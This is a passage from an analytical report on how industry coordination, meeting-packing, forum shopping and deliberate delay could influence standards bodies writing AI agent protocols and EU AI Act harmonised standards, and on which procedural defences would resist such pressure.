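The W3C does some of its work on agents in community groups. Anyone can join these groups without paying for membership, and starting one takes only five supporters. The groups' reports are not W3C standards, although a working group may later build on them.

The mailing list archive of W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group, *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by thread* (2025), shows how small this work can be. On 13 November 2025, one participant was looking for "1 more supporter" to start another group, on how agents communicate meaning. Latchwell could supply all five supporters a new group needs from one office and start its own group the same week.

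The company would gain a page on the W3C's website and a report that careless buyers might mistake for a standard. To turn the report into a standard, the company would still need a working group with an approved charter, and W3C members could object at that stage. The low barrier is therefore reasonable as long as people know that a community group's report is not a standard.

### Which form of volume would work?

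The four forms of coordinated volume have very different chances in these projects.

| | agentproto | MCP | A2A | W3C community groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | Could swing a show of hands | Little effect | Little effect | Could take over a small group |
| More documents | Would slow the group | Would take up maintainers' time | Would take up the committee's time | Few people have to read them |
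| More messages | Could hide a good objection | Maintainers can ignore them | The committee can ignore them | Could drive volunteers away |
| More formal objections | Appeals could take months | Few formal steps to exploit | Few formal steps to exploit | Mostly possible once a working group is proposed |
| Who would notice | Anyone who compares attendance with the archive | People who follow the project's public work | People who follow the project's public work | The group's few regulars |

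In Vienna, 87 more supporters would have given the draft scope a majority. That seems a worryingly small number, given that Huawei alone had 31 people there. But the chairs would then have taken the result to the mailing list, where any recruited supporters would have had to answer the people who thought the scope too broad. Anyone could also have counted the recruits from the attendance list, provided the recruits had given their real employers.

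The more serious danger for agentproto is having too many drafts to review. A sponsor could submit many that fit the charter, each with a plausible new idea, and the people best able to judge them are also busy with OAuth and other groups. The best defence would be to adopt a few drafts at the start and require working code before considering alternatives. This would favour Cisco and other companies that can build prototypes quickly, so the group should still accept a short written description of a security flaw from anyone.

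For MCP and A2A, an attacker would gain more influence by hiring one respected maintainer than by sending a thousand proposals. Other maintainers are the people most likely to notice, and some of them work for competitors. Rivalry between companies is a useful check, but it works badly when they all want the same thing, such as fewer confirmation requests interrupting a purchase.

### Taking a proposal elsewhere

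A bloc that loses in one organisation can take its proposal to another, a tactic known as forum shopping. Something similar happened with the NSA's ciphers, which ISO published in standards for radio tags soon after the encryption experts had cancelled them. A bloc seeking to influence agent standards would have many more organisations to choose from. Besides the IETF and the W3C, Flanagan lists ISO, IEEE, OASIS, the OpenID Foundation, the Linux Foundation and the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, as working on parts of AI standards.

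Forum shopping is hard to distinguish from an honest search for the right place. In Vienna, the chairs asked people to take detailed discussion of discovery, identity, authorisation, MCP and A2A to other groups. Of the six companies behind agentproto, only Cisco has a seat on A2A's committee. The other five have an obvious reason to prefer an organisation where anyone can take part, but that doesn't show they first tried and failed to change A2A.

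The history of agent discovery, or how one agent finds another, is similarly ambiguous. An IETF agenda (2025) shows that Jim Mozley presented a proposal on the subject in November 2025. Forkast, a news site, reports that the IETF's leadership declined an earlier request for a session on an approach based on DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. In July 2026 the topic had its own session, IETF's *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (DAWN)* (2026), two days before agentproto's. Returning with a broader proposal after a refusal is usually the right response to criticism, but it becomes a problem if the new audience doesn't know what the old one objected to.

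People who take part in several organisations are the most likely to notice. Dave Raggett of the W3C, for example, described the plans for agentproto to a W3C mailing list when its proponents still expected to base their own protocol on A2A. In March 2026 the IETF also held a session to map work on agents at the W3C, 3GPP and the Linux Foundation, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*. But such coordination creates more reading. The organisers of a side meeting on agent security that month sent *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting* to six IETF mailing lists at once.

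Standards groups could require anyone who submits a proposal to state where they had submitted it before, what happened, and which objections remained open. An honest author could do this in ten minutes, and the new group would not have to rediscover a known flaw. Flanagan found less direct duplication between the IETF and the W3C than one might expect, so the list of earlier submissions would often be short.

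No such rule applies to a company that avoids standards bodies altogether. *Building the Agent Host Protocol for sessions that continue across devices*, by GitHub engineers Peet and Lourens (November 2026), presented an open protocol that keeps an agent's session available across editors, phones and the cloud. It overlaps with what agentproto wanted to standardise. The Personal Agent Protocol, published on its own website, lets a hotel allow any agent to search for rooms but require the user's approval for a booking, which would suit Amina well. But another company could publish an equally open protocol without the approval step, and if enough hotels adopted it, the people who had argued for approval at the IETF would have nobody to appeal to.

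## How resistant are the AI safety standards backed by governments?

A company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU must comply with the AI Act, whereas a hotel can ignore any agent protocol the IETF publishes. The easiest way to comply with the Act will be to follow standards that outside experts are still writing. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of a regulated product or is used in areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Amina's booking agent would probably not qualify, but an agent that screens job applicants would.

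### What legal force adds to the reward

The Act relies on the standards to define much of what it requires. For example, it requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system to an "acceptable" level, without specifying how an engineer should determine that level. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, notes that companies can assess most high-risk systems themselves. If a standard is vague, a company could therefore put a system on the market without any outsider checking how it had interpreted the standard.

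Latchwell's pairing method would have made Latchwell money at its rivals' expense, so the rivals had a reason to resist it. Suppose instead that one draft standard required every developer of hiring agents to test for bias whenever the underlying model changed, and another required only a written policy on testing. The weaker draft would save all the developers money, so they would not have the same reason to resist it.

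The European Commission requested the AI standards from CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. National standards bodies then collect comments in a public enquiry and normally hold a formal vote. Finally, the Commission checks the text and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

The last step is a defence because the European Commission can reject a text that most countries support. The Commission wrote in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. But the Commission can't rewrite a standard, and rejecting one that is already late is awkward.

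### One standard in 41 months

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and a change to the Act itself.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission extends the deadline to August 2025, which JTC 21 also misses |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt a faster procedure |
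| Mid-2026 | The EU adopts the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring take effect, 16 months later than planned |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products take effect |

The first standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems of companies that provide high-risk AI. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The other standards were still in development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, which power many agents. Instead, it points developers to a code of practice, which doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

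Some of the delay has ordinary causes. A presentation published by the Council of the European Union lists the technical novelty of the work, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the many experts who joined having never drafted a standard. A committee can also slow down simply because many people want to take part, as happened in some IETF groups.

At least one dispute had more to do with competing interests. According to an expert interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory, large US technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as its quality management standard. Others objected that 42001 covers an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. The dispute delayed the start of work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected the companies wanted the delay.

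That is possible, but the companies may have preferred a text they already followed, since winning would have given them a standard quickly. The Commission eventually ruled 42001 unsuitable because it deals with risk to the organisation, while the Act deals with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. An early ruling might have saved much of that year.

### The faster procedure

As a first step, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering proposals for new work that had no direct link to the Commission's request. The pause began on 30 September 2025, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported, and lasts until the working groups have dealt with the comments from the public enquiry on the requested standards. This is a good defence against flooding because a secretary can apply it without judging a proposal's merits, but it also delays useful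 ideas that the Commission didn't ask for.

Two weeks later the boards went much further. Under the measures in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups could still make final comments on the drafts, and anyone could still take part in the public enquiry. But if the enquiry was positive, the boards would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next edition.

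JTC 21 could therefore publish a standard despite a sound objection that nobody had answered. If someone reported a flaw as serious as the replay attack during the enquiry, and enough countries approved the draft anyway, the correction would have to wait. Under rough consensus as Resnick describes it, a group could not publish until it had answered the objection.

MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key participants opposed the change. The law firm CMS also reported that committee members had warned it could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. They had a strong reason to hurry because the Act's original start date was then less than ten months away.

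The new procedure gives people fewer chances to flood the committee but makes capture easier, because persuading a small drafting group takes fewer people than persuading several working groups. Faster work was supposed to justify this risk, but the procedure has not clearly sped things up. CEN and CENELEC wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, and by late October the Commission had cited only one of them.

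### Who sits on JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 or whom others described as taking part, and added a few from other public sources. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies (55% combined), 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%), and 13 came from civil society (9%). Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the 143.

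Companies and consultancies plausibly supply a majority of the experts, but this is not certain. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts took part. If there were exactly 200, the group's online search missed 57. The share from companies and consultancies would be 39% if none of the missing experts worked for either, and 68% if all of them did. The group saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. But consultants have more to gain than civil servants from advertising their membership, because it can win them clients, so the true share may be somewhat below 55%.

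The Commission has given two different answers on whether industry holds a majority. In January 2025 it accepted that industry was still in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, in its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey, run in March 2025, was not led by industry, since ETUC, the European trade union confederation, chaired the task group that ran it. But the results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check them. The survey may also have counted as "independents" some of the consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory grouped with industry.

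CEN and CENELEC responded to the wider criticism by pointing to their efforts to inform the public, including a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. These efforts help people follow the work but don't show who pays the experts.

Some in industry share the complaint about influence. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) describe an imbalance of participation and influence in the committees, and worry about how the standards will affect start-ups. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Small AI companies may have as much trouble being heard as consumer groups do.

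### Seven countries, one manager

When several people take the same position, their shared employer may matter more to the decision than how many of them there are. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries raise their hands and make very similar points, then realised that "they all have the same line manager".

A company with offices in several EU countries can join several of the national standards bodies that vote on harmonised standards and send an expert through each. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members of the national AI committee came from industry. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The head of a delegation must present the position agreed at home but can still influence how others understand it.

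Controlling a national position might take fewer recruits than joined the Swedish committee before the OOXML vote. One official estimated that about twenty people on a national AI committee follow the work and no more than five write the text, so three dependable drafters could have a lot of influence. Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence points more towards capture than packing, because it describes this kind of steady presence rather than a rush of new members before a ballot.

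Other participants would struggle to notice either. In meetings they see only an expert's name and country, and consultants don't have to declare their clients publicly. Under the code of conduct, participants are not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. At the IEEE, by contrast, the consultants in 802.20 had to name their clients or lose their votes.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 and asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission answered that conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI companies whose expertise JTC 21 needs. This is a good argument for letting those companies' employees take part, but it doesn't justify withholding the names of committee members' employers. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model before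 the committee's composition could be published.

The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, it announced that it had asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The EU's top court has held that the public has an overriding interest in reading finished harmonised standards, but as the Ombudsman observed in April, the court has not decided whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants.

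### What civil society's seat costs

EU law gives four organisations a right to take part on behalf of small companies, consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no vote. The Commission pays them a combined average of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, not only AI. ETUC, which represents workers, receives €366,000 of that. Its representative, Natalia Giorgi, said that attending the meetings and combining everyone's feedback was a full-time job. Experts usually cover their own travel. One expert from another non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents.

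Even so, these organisations have influence beyond their numbers. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management, two of the most important subjects. ETUC has also shown how to organise people without flooding a committee. When two drafts went to an internal ballot in June 2025, its task force met and sent one consolidated set of comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*.

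The EESC, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society, calls for more funding and simpler access in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*. Paying for a few full-time experts would probably achieve more than adding seats, because a part-time volunteer can't follow several drafts at once.

### How ISO and IEC's text reaches European law

Much of the contest takes place before a text reaches JTC 21. SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, writes international standards that JTC 21's official scope requires it to consider adopting (iTeh Standards, *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*). By June 2025, CEN and CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI, most of which came from ISO/IEC (ETUC newsletter, June 2025). More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was then developing closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

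SC 42 relies on national votes, so it has the weakness that OOXML exposed. In January 2025 a Huawei vice-president chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. The four organisations with a right to take part at CEN and CENELEC have no automatic right to attend SC 42. A consumer group that wanted to influence both the European and international texts would have to pay for the work twice.

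Even SC 42's vocabulary could matter for agents, though few people would think to recruit opponents for a vote on terminology. Europe adopted the committee's terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2023. If a later edition limited the term "AI agent" to systems that never ask a person for approval, Amina's agent, which asks before it pays, could fall outside every standard that borrowed the definition.

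The dispute over 42001 shows that Europe doesn't have to accept what SC 42 produces. But a European committee that is already late will be tempted to start from an international text. If it does, the people who wrote that text will already have settled many questions.

### A government that writes the text itself

In the United States, NIST can avoid most of these problems because its own staff decide what to write. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the initiative's aims as agents that people can adopt with confidence, that act securely for their users and that work together. These aims fit Amina's needs better than JTC 21's list of high-risk uses does.

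NIST's first steps were mostly requests for information. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists three deadlines: 9 March for comments on securing agents, 20 March for requests to join listening sessions on barriers to adopting AI, and 2 April for comments on a paper about agent identity. The firm advises institutions to take part early because the results may later influence government purchasing and supervision. State law can add to this influence. Texas's 2025 AI law, for instance, protects some companies that discover their own violations if they substantially follow NIST's risk framework or another recognised one.

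People who respond to a request for information don't get a vote. If Latchwell's salespeople sent NIST a thousand comments with the same five arguments, the agency's staff could examine just those five. They wouldn't have to answer each sender, as an ISO/IEC committee would, or defend a finding of consensus. A thousand different AI-written arguments would still take a long time to read, but the staff could decide which to prioritize.

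Because no outside committee votes on NIST's standards, NIST can also ignore a good objection. It kept the Dual EC random number generator in its standard after independent researchers had described the possible back door. A government agency that writes a standard should therefore publish its answers to the main technical objections, even where the law doesn't require it.

The government's priorities can also determine what a standard requires before anyone comments on it. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the first of the initiative's three aims is to support industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies. That is a legitimate policy, but it gives NIST a reason to be wary of requirements that would slow American companies down. A lobbyist who persuades a senior official doesn't need to recruit a large group of participants,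 and a new administration can change the aims without persuading any engineers.

Europe faces a similar choice. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Shaw argue that the Commission should lead the writing of rules on politically contested digital products. These rules, called common specifications, would replace standards from private committees. Elected politicians can hold the Commission to account more easily than they can JTC 21. But companies would then concentrate their lobbying on the Commission, a single, familiar target.

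### Which form of volume would work?

| | JTC 21 | SC 42 | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people | Could shift national positions, and others may not see who employs them | Could shift national votes, as with OOXML | Little effect, since nobody votes |
| More documents | The pause on unrelated proposals keeps most of them out | Members must first agree to consider an outside document | Staff choose what to use |
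| More comments | Would exhaust the few drafters, or wait for the next edition | The committee must respond to each one | Staff can group them, but may miss a good one |
| More formal objections | After citation, only EU countries and the Parliament can object | Appeals are hard to win | Few formal steps to exploit |
| Main weakness | Employers and clients stay hidden | National committees set their own membership rules | Political direction |

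JTC 21 is the most exposed of the three to hidden coordination. The Commission's officials partly compensate by following the work and reviewing drafts, but the committee's online platform shows them only which national body appointed each expert. Publishing each expert's employer and clients would take little effort and would let a chair count seven colleagues as one interest.

### Would delay be enough?

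An opponent of regulation might try to delay or block a standard rather than influence its contents. Under the original Act, this would have been risky because the rules for high-risk uses would have applied from August 2026 with or without standards. Late standards would have hurt companies most, since they would have had to comply without a recognised way to show it.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules, partly because the standards were late. EU banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Many of them had reasonable grounds, since Kilian and colleagues estimate that companies need at least 12 months to apply the standards once they exist. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had only given itself more time.

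If compliance would cost the maker of a hiring agent €100,000 a month, a 16-month postponement would save it €1.6 million. A stubborn delegate who could raise the chance of such a postponement by just ten percentage points would be worth €160,000 to that company, and €3.2 million to twenty companies like it. The delegate could do this by asking for one more round of careful review, without winning an argument or openly opposing the standard.

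Nobody has shown that a company deliberately delayed a standard at JTC 21, and the committee had enough legitimate reasons to be slow. But companies have now seen a late standard help to postpone a law, which gives them more reason to try. The new dates in the Act are fixed, so further delay would help them only if politicians agreed to postpone the rules again.

The Commission could reduce the reward for stalling by preparing common specifications as a substitute for the standards. If companies expected it to issue them whenever JTC 21 missed a deadline, anyone who stalled the committee would risk having rules written without them. In February 2026, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help companies that want to comply, but would do less to discourage those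 waiting for the next postponement.
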